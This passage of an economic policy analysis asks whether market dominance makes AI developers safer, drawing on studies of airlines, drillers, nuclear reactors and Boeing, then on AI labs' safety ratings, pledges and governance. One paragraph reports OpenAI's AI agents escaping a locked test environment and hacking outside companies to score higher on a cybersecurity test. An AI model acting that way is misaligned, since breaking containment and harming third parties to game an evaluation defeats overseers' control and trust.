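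Regulators cannot inspect every airline equally, and the studies differ on where to focus inspections. Rose's results suggest concentrating on smaller airlines with falling profits. Madsen would focus more on airlines close to their financial goals. Stamolampros recommends more checks on the whole industry when fuel prices rise.

No government agency inspects AI developers' safety work as thoroughly as the FAA inspects large airlines. AI developers may therefore be more like the smaller airlines in Rose's study, which probably had more freedom to choose how much to spend on safety. If so, a developer under financial pressure would be more likely to cut safety work, whatever its market share. But most people who die in air crashes are passengers or crew, so these studies provide little evidence about whether a profitable company would spend more to protect people who are neither its customers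 nor its employees.

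## Profit, market position and safety in other industries

Researchers cannot easily tell from airline records whether cash, assets at risk or close inspection makes a carrier safer, because the same carriers often have all three. In other industries, a tax break, a new law or the sale of a power station has sometimes changed one of these factors and left the others largely unchanged.

### Money to spend

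*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the companies that owned them. Employee injuries happen often enough to reveal changes from one year to the next. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Earlier studies had found smaller effects from government inspections that ended in a fine.

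Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. The link may only mean that well-run companies have both more cash and safer factories. So Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers a company's injury rate by 8% to 12%. The response was strongest at companies with a lot of debt.

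Any one of these comparisons could be misleading, because the companies affected by the event may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the three events affected largely unrelated sets of companies, so hidden differences would have had to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence.

Cutting back on safety probably costs companies money in the long run. Companies with one standard deviation more injuries were worth 6.1% less, perhaps because dangerous employers have to pay higher wages and lose more working time.

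Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. The sample was small, and the study counted violations instead of injuries. A company can save money in ways that hurt people without committing a violation that an inspector would notice.

Debt seems to affect customers too. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, recalled products more often and had more serious recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of product failures, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. But a company short of money has good reason to avoid an expensive recall, so recall data probably understate the link between debt and product failures.

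These studies show that a shortage of money makes companies less safe, but they don't show that a company with plenty will spend it on safety. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, partly blamed a decision, driven by pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

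### Assets at risk

Texas offers an unusually direct test of Shavell's theory that firms take too little care when they cannot pay for the harm they do. An oil or gas well can pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it when production ends, and a driller can avoid the expense of plugging by going bankrupt. In 2001 the state began to require a bond from every driller. The usual bond is an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a set amount, if the driller goes out of business without cleaning up. Insurers charge more to drillers with little money or a bad safety record.

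Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and renewal dates fell throughout the year for reasons unrelated to safety. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the rule from other changes in the industry.

About 6% of drillers left the market at once, almost 70% more than normal, according to an earlier version of the study in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015). Most were small, and they were more likely than other drillers to have poor environmental records. Among the drillers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Drillers abandoned far fewer wells without plugging them and had fewer blowouts.

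The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones. Shavell's theory predicts this, because the large drillers already had enough to lose. The finding is also some of the best evidence about harm to strangers, since a family with a polluted well may never have dealt with the company that drilled nearby.

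The result favours large firms, but a large firm need not be dominant. Texas had almost 5,000 oil and gas producers in 2012, so the largest 20% would have been about 1,000 companies. A driller could have enough at stake to behave responsibly with only a tiny share of the market.

Large companies can also avoid plugging their old wells by selling them. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes the results. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that large companies sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large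 companies kept.

Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small company with low costs can keep an old well producing after a large one would have given up, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to stay in production. But plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A company with $2 million in annual revenue would need a whole year's revenue to plug 20 wells at $100,000 each, so it could easily abandon them instead.

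The bonds have not solved the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed. At least eight had burst with salty water since October 2024. A new law on plugging inactive wells takes effect in 2027.

A dominant AI developer could shift its risks in a similar way by licensing its model for the most dangerous uses to companies with little money. It would collect the fees, and the companies most exposed to lawsuits would be least able to pay damages.

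### Who pays when a reactor stops

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all of America's nuclear reactors. When a reactor broke down, the utility ran a more expensive coal or gas plant instead and usually recovered the cost from its customers. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. These companies had to sell electricity at market prices, so they bore the loss themselves when a reactor stopped.

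Some policymakers feared that companies buying nuclear reactors from utilities would neglect safety to increase their profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

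Davis and Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity, mainly because they were shut down less. That makes the safety results more impressive, since a reactor that runs longer has more chances to go wrong.

Hausman's explanation is that the same maintenance keeps a reactor safe and keeps it running. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so almost everything it earns is profit. Davis and Wolfram estimate that a typical plant with two reactors makes about $120,000 for each extra hour it operates. A two-week shutdown would therefore cost its owner about $40 million, on top of any repairs.

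The improvement in safety may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The evidence that profit-seeking owners made reactors safer is therefore weak, but there is little sign that these owners made reactors more dangerous. In a 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram estimated that automatic emergency shutdowns fell by 30% after a sale. They could not rule out no effect, but could rule out an increase of more than 5%.

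The sales also concentrated the industry, and by 2009 three companies controlled about a third of its capacity. A company with many reactors can employ its own specialists for jobs that each reactor needs only every 18 months, such as refuelling, and can share what it learns at one plant with the others. FirstEnergy, which took over three plants, held a conference call about potential problems at 7:30 every morning.

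In the same draft, Davis and Wolfram tried to separate this effect from the effect of the sales. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with about half a percentage point more output, though most versions of the estimate were not statistically significant. The average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors in the mid-1990s and more than six by 2009. At half a point each, the additional reactors would account for a gain of perhaps two points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from making owners pay for stoppages. These figures are for output, and the draft does not give separate figures for safety.

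Concentration also didn't give these companies much market power. Nuclear power supplied only a fifth of American electricity, so the three largest owners' reactors together produced about 7% of the total. The study is good evidence that running many similar plants helps a little, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of dominance.

Hausman emphasizes that the incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The industry had seen such closures shortly before the sales, when Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors, and some of those reactors stayed shut for a year or more. Without that threat, an owner might have kept a faulty reactor running to earn its $120,000 an hour. Hausman adds that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that the results may not hold for a plant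 about to close, which has no future profits to protect.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people, even though Boeing had nearly everything that is supposed to make a company careful. It made a profit of $10.5 billion in 2018. Airbus was its only large competitor, and airlines could not easily switch because Airbus had years of orders to fill. Federal officials also had to approve Boeing's designs.

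In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in September 2020 that Boeing had rushed to match a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. This promise gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, which the pilots' manuals did not mention.

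Boeing could have afforded a second sensor reading and better training. It had spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares since 2013. It had only one serious rival but still faced pressure to hurry, because losing a big order to Airbus could mean losing that airline for decades.

The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, by common estimates. That is several times the value of the lives lost, which comes to about $3.5 billion at $10 million per life. A company that had foreseen this loss would have found almost any fix worth its price. The threat of such a large loss did not prevent the crashes because the people making decisions had convinced themselves that Boeing would not incur it. They had assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and react within about four seconds, although one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator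 in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

Most of the cost came from the grounding of the aircraft, which lasted 20 months in the United States. Regulators were slow to order it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The House committee also criticized the FAA for leaving much of the safety approval to Boeing employees.

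In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its factory workers adequately, and also faulted the FAA's oversight. The FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine, which is trivial for Boeing. The FAA also limited Boeing to 38 new 737s a month, which mattered far more, and did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025.

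In November 2025, a judge dismissed the criminal case over the crashes after Boeing reached a $1.1 billion agreement with the Justice Department. In January 2026, Boeing reported its first annual profit since 2018, because it had sold a navigation business. A company with more competitors might not have survived the previous seven years. One case cannot show how often profitable firms fail in this way, but it shows that wealth, market position and a very large penalty are not always enough to prevent safety failures.

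### What a dominant AI developer would have

The table sorts the findings by the cause they support.

| Possible cause of better safety | Strongest evidence | Would dominance provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money to spend | Injuries fell when companies received more cash | Probably, but the developer could spend the money on something else |
| Assets at risk | Bonds changed small Texas drillers and not large ones | Yes, for accidents it could pay for |
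| Bearing the cost of a stoppage | Sold reactors ran for longer with no clear loss of safety | Yes, if someone would stop an unsafe model |
| Concentrated ownership | Operators of many reactors got slightly more output from each | Yes, but the benefit looks small |
| Outside supervision | Shutdowns and groundings cost firms far more than fines | No |

The evidence is strongest for money and assets, and both matter most to firms that have little of them. A startup that can barely pay its staff might become much safer with more funding. A developer that already has enough of both would gain less safety by taking over a competitor.

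Dominance could even weaken outside supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close one of 103 reactors without causing blackouts. If hospitals, banks and government offices all relied on one developer's model, a regulator would find it much harder to order the developer to withdraw it. The developer would know that, so the threat of withdrawal would give it less reason to be careful.

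### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

Small failures happen regularly in factories, oil fields and reactors. If nothing changes, a factory that averages 30 injuries a year has less than a 4% chance of having 20 or fewer in a given year, so a manager who sees the number fall that far can be fairly confident that something has improved. Insurers can use records of these failures to set premiums, and economists can use them to find out which safety measures work.

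A record without disasters is much less informative. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the careless developer has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 99% chance. Someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or careful should be only 52% confident that it is careful after seeing ten years without a catastrophe. Customers, insurers and the developer's own managers would all have this difficulty in judging safety from a clean record.

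Industries at risk of rare disasters therefore watch for smaller warning signs. Hausman assumes that reactors with fewer fires and malfunctions are also less likely to melt down. This is reasonable for reactors, because engineers know much about how small faults can combine into a large one, but it does not hold everywhere. After the Texas City explosion, a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. That rate reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which had little to do with the risk of a tower full of fuel overflowing.

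An AI developer could make the same mistake if it concluded that its model could not help someone release a virus because the model was giving fewer wrong answers and deleting fewer files by accident.

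## What the leading AI developers spend and do on safety

No AI developer has an accident record long enough to compare with an airline's, so evidence about developers' incentives has to come from their safety budgets, outside ratings and conduct. The leading companies do more safety work than those behind them, but size and wealth don't explain the differences well. The leaders have also become reluctant to promise restraint that their rivals don't match.

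### A market without a settled leader

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, though their ranking depends on the measure. OpenAI has the best-known consumer product in ChatGPT, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Google can put its Gemini models into products that people already use. Exact market shares are hard to calculate, partly because Google's AI revenue is mixed in with its other revenue.

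Anthropic's finances are easier to see because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. At that pace, a company's revenue would more than quadruple in a year. If an equally large rival grew by 20% a quarter, the faster-growing company would have 68% of their combined revenue after a year.

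Observers can disagree about who is ahead at a given moment. In mid-September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. Six weeks later, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others during the third quarter, partly because people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that might lose its lead within months has little reason to pay for safety research whose benefits would go to whoever leads the market in five years.

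### Safety budgets and ratings

Developers say little about what they spend on safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which is too vague to compare with other developers' spending. OpenAI was more specific in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team ten months later, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received the promised share.

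The Frontier Model Forum's fund for outside safety research is just over $10 million, or about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. But most safety work takes place inside the companies, where outsiders cannot easily measure it.

Safety budgets are not available, so the broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, working in the areas they knew best, graded nine companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with an A worth 4. The table shows three of the areas.

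| Developer | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | D- | No |
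| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their highest grades for sharing information and their lowest for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. These grades would be expected if developers neglect the work whose benefits spread most widely. They could also reflect that existential safety is the hardest area, since nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably.

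The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute cannot check whether their statements are true. The four companies that did not answer its survey have the four lowest scores. They may do less safety work or only say less about it, but not answering lowers a company's score either way. The index also has almost no information on some important spending, such as the cost of protecting a model from theft.

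The institute has strong views. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Outside experts set the grades, but the institute chose the experts and the indicators.

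### Whether larger or richer developers do more

The three American leaders have the three best grades, and two much smaller companies, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the worst. But among rich companies, having more money seems to make little difference. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is far richer than Anthropic but ranks below it. Meta, also very rich, gets a D+, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, fails.

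Comparing each company with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines, gives no more support to the idea that growth improves safety. Anthropic grew rapidly in the first half of 2026, but its grade stayed at the C+ it received in the winter 2025 edition. OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. These comparisons cover only about six months, and reviewers may expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous.

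Lack of cash does not limit Anthropic's safety work. According to Mowshowitz, it has $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. But it has committed to about $800 billion of computing power, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Such commitments may put pressure on a company as debt does, because it has to keep growing to meet them. In Cohn and Wardlaw's study, workplaces became more dangerous when their owners took on more debt.

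Nine companies are too few to settle whether company size and safety are correlated. The observed correlation would have to be at least 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of nine companies would detect it less than one time in five.

The companies also differ in too many other ways for their grades to show the effect of size. The leading companies have more dangerous models to test and attract more attention from governments. Managers' beliefs may matter too. The index's reviewers say that Mistral's leadership plays down the risks of advanced AI, which could explain its low grade better than its size does. But the index also grades what leaders say about extreme risks, so a company with a dismissive leader would score lower even if its engineers were careful.

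### Promises that depend on rivals

Changes to safety policies show the effect of competition more directly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some now make the promise conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

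This is roughly what the race models predict. If fear of rivals is the only reason for the condition, a developer with no serious rivals could keep an unconditional promise, so these changes are some of the better evidence that competition weakens safety.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing or pausing AI development in some circumstances, but according to the institute, only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A merger of the American leaders would not remove this condition. A dominant American developer could still cite Chinese competitors as a reason not to slow down or pause, and it would have a commercial reason to exaggerate how close they were.

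The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company that judges for itself whether a rival has been reckless can usually find a reason to continue.

### Restraint without an agreement

Developers have nevertheless held back voluntarily several times in 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The breaches hurt other companies but also put OpenAI's reputation and legal position at risk, so the pause could have been in its commercial interest.

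On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. This protected third parties and gave up only modest sales, because OpenAI could still sell the model's other abilities. OpenAI also knew that the government might intervene, because in June the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

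Anthropic's delay in the autumn probably cost more. Lotz reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

If all of Anthropic's sales depended on its newest model and grew by 45% a quarter, delaying everything by six weeks would reduce its revenue at any given time by roughly 16%, or $2.6 billion in a quarter like the third. The actual cost is probably much lower because customers keep paying for older models, though a rival could use the six weeks to win some of them over. Anthropic also gets some of the benefit, since stolen weights would be a disaster for the company as well as for the public.

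On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects almost everyone who uses the internet. They said they had told the American government and were withholding their methods. They also decided to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

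A developer gives up fairly little by keeping such an attack secret. It could hardly sell the attack to ordinary customers, its own systems are among those at risk, and a leak would make tougher regulation more likely. The companies did give up some scientific prestige, and they are adding safeguards that may make their models refuse some legitimate requests. They acted responsibly, but this is weak evidence that either company would make a large sacrifice for outsiders.

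Anthropic seems to have based its decision on the likely harm. Days earlier it had disclosed a different attack, which targeted the mathematics behind newer encryption standards but would need an impractical amount of computing power.

Two companies found weaknesses independently, which also shows a limit to what dominance could achieve. No developer, however large, can keep others from discovering a mathematical weakness. The companies made this point when they wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones. Keeping quiet about a weakness gives people time to replace the cryptography, but a developer with 90% of the market still could not replace it for them.

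### Calls for common rules

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI responded that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

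Signing required little sacrifice, because the statement contained no request to stop work. Still, many of these employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their support suggests that they care about more than profit.

On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September, they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

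In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. VandeHei and Allen add that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

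David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's biggest companies would shape the rules in their own favour. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

The objection is reasonable for audits and risk assessments. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend half of its revenue. Legislators could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

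Sacks's argument fits the waiting period less well. A delay does the most harm to a company that has just built a better model, and it would hardly affect a business adapting somebody else's. A slowdown could still protect the leaders by keeping every company in its current position, and Karpf points out that Anthropic called for one when it seemed to be ahead. Although only one of the four laboratories can be in the lead, all of them are well ahead of newcomers.

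Anthropic's own waiting period shows how much rivals matter. The company has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but it wants the law to make every frontier developer wait four to six times as long. Even a company that sincerely wanted more caution would behave this way if it feared losing its place. Mowshowitz sees similar competitive pressure in Anthropic's share prospectus. On his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and most of its plans for slowing down depend on the whole industry taking part.

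It is hard to judge a developer's sincerity from proposals that have not yet required anyone to give up much. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. A company's lobbying on a particular bill, where it stands to lose something, is probably a better guide to its sincerity than a general call for regulation.

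### Founders' aims and company control

Some safety spending may reflect what the founders care about more than what the company earns from it. Amodei says Anthropic set out to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good safety practices. This works partly through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

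Amodei thinks the leading company can do more to get others to improve their safety practices, though leading also accelerates the field. If he is right, a leader's safety work has benefits that don't appear in its own accounts. But a monopolist would have no competitors to influence, and its safety researchers would have nowhere better to go if it stopped listening to them.

Anthropic has also written its aims into its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty leaves directors a lot of discretion, and Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue to enforce it, so other people the company affects could not.

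The trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's directors is meant to be more independent because its trustees have no financial stake. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust looks better suited to ensuring good corporate governance than to overseeing AI safety. The founders hold a majority of the other votes, which protects safety spending from impatient shareholders for as long as the founders support it.

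OpenAI's history shows how formal control can fail. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company would have been worth little without its staff. Competition for researchers, which Amodei credits with spreading good practices, made it much easier for the staff to defeat the board. A board that tried to halt a profitable model could face the same threat, although the 2023 dispute was not clearly about safety.

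Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that his worries did not lead him to postpone his company's share sale. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators will achieve much, because they lack the serious government penalties available to the bank regulators Amodei compares them to.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it lost a contract after refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Most of the people the refusal would protect were not customers, so profit is not an obvious motive, although it may have impressed some customers and recruits.

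Yet Anthropic's principles allowed a good deal of military use. When journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He also said the use did not violate the company's "red lines", because a human had made the final decision.
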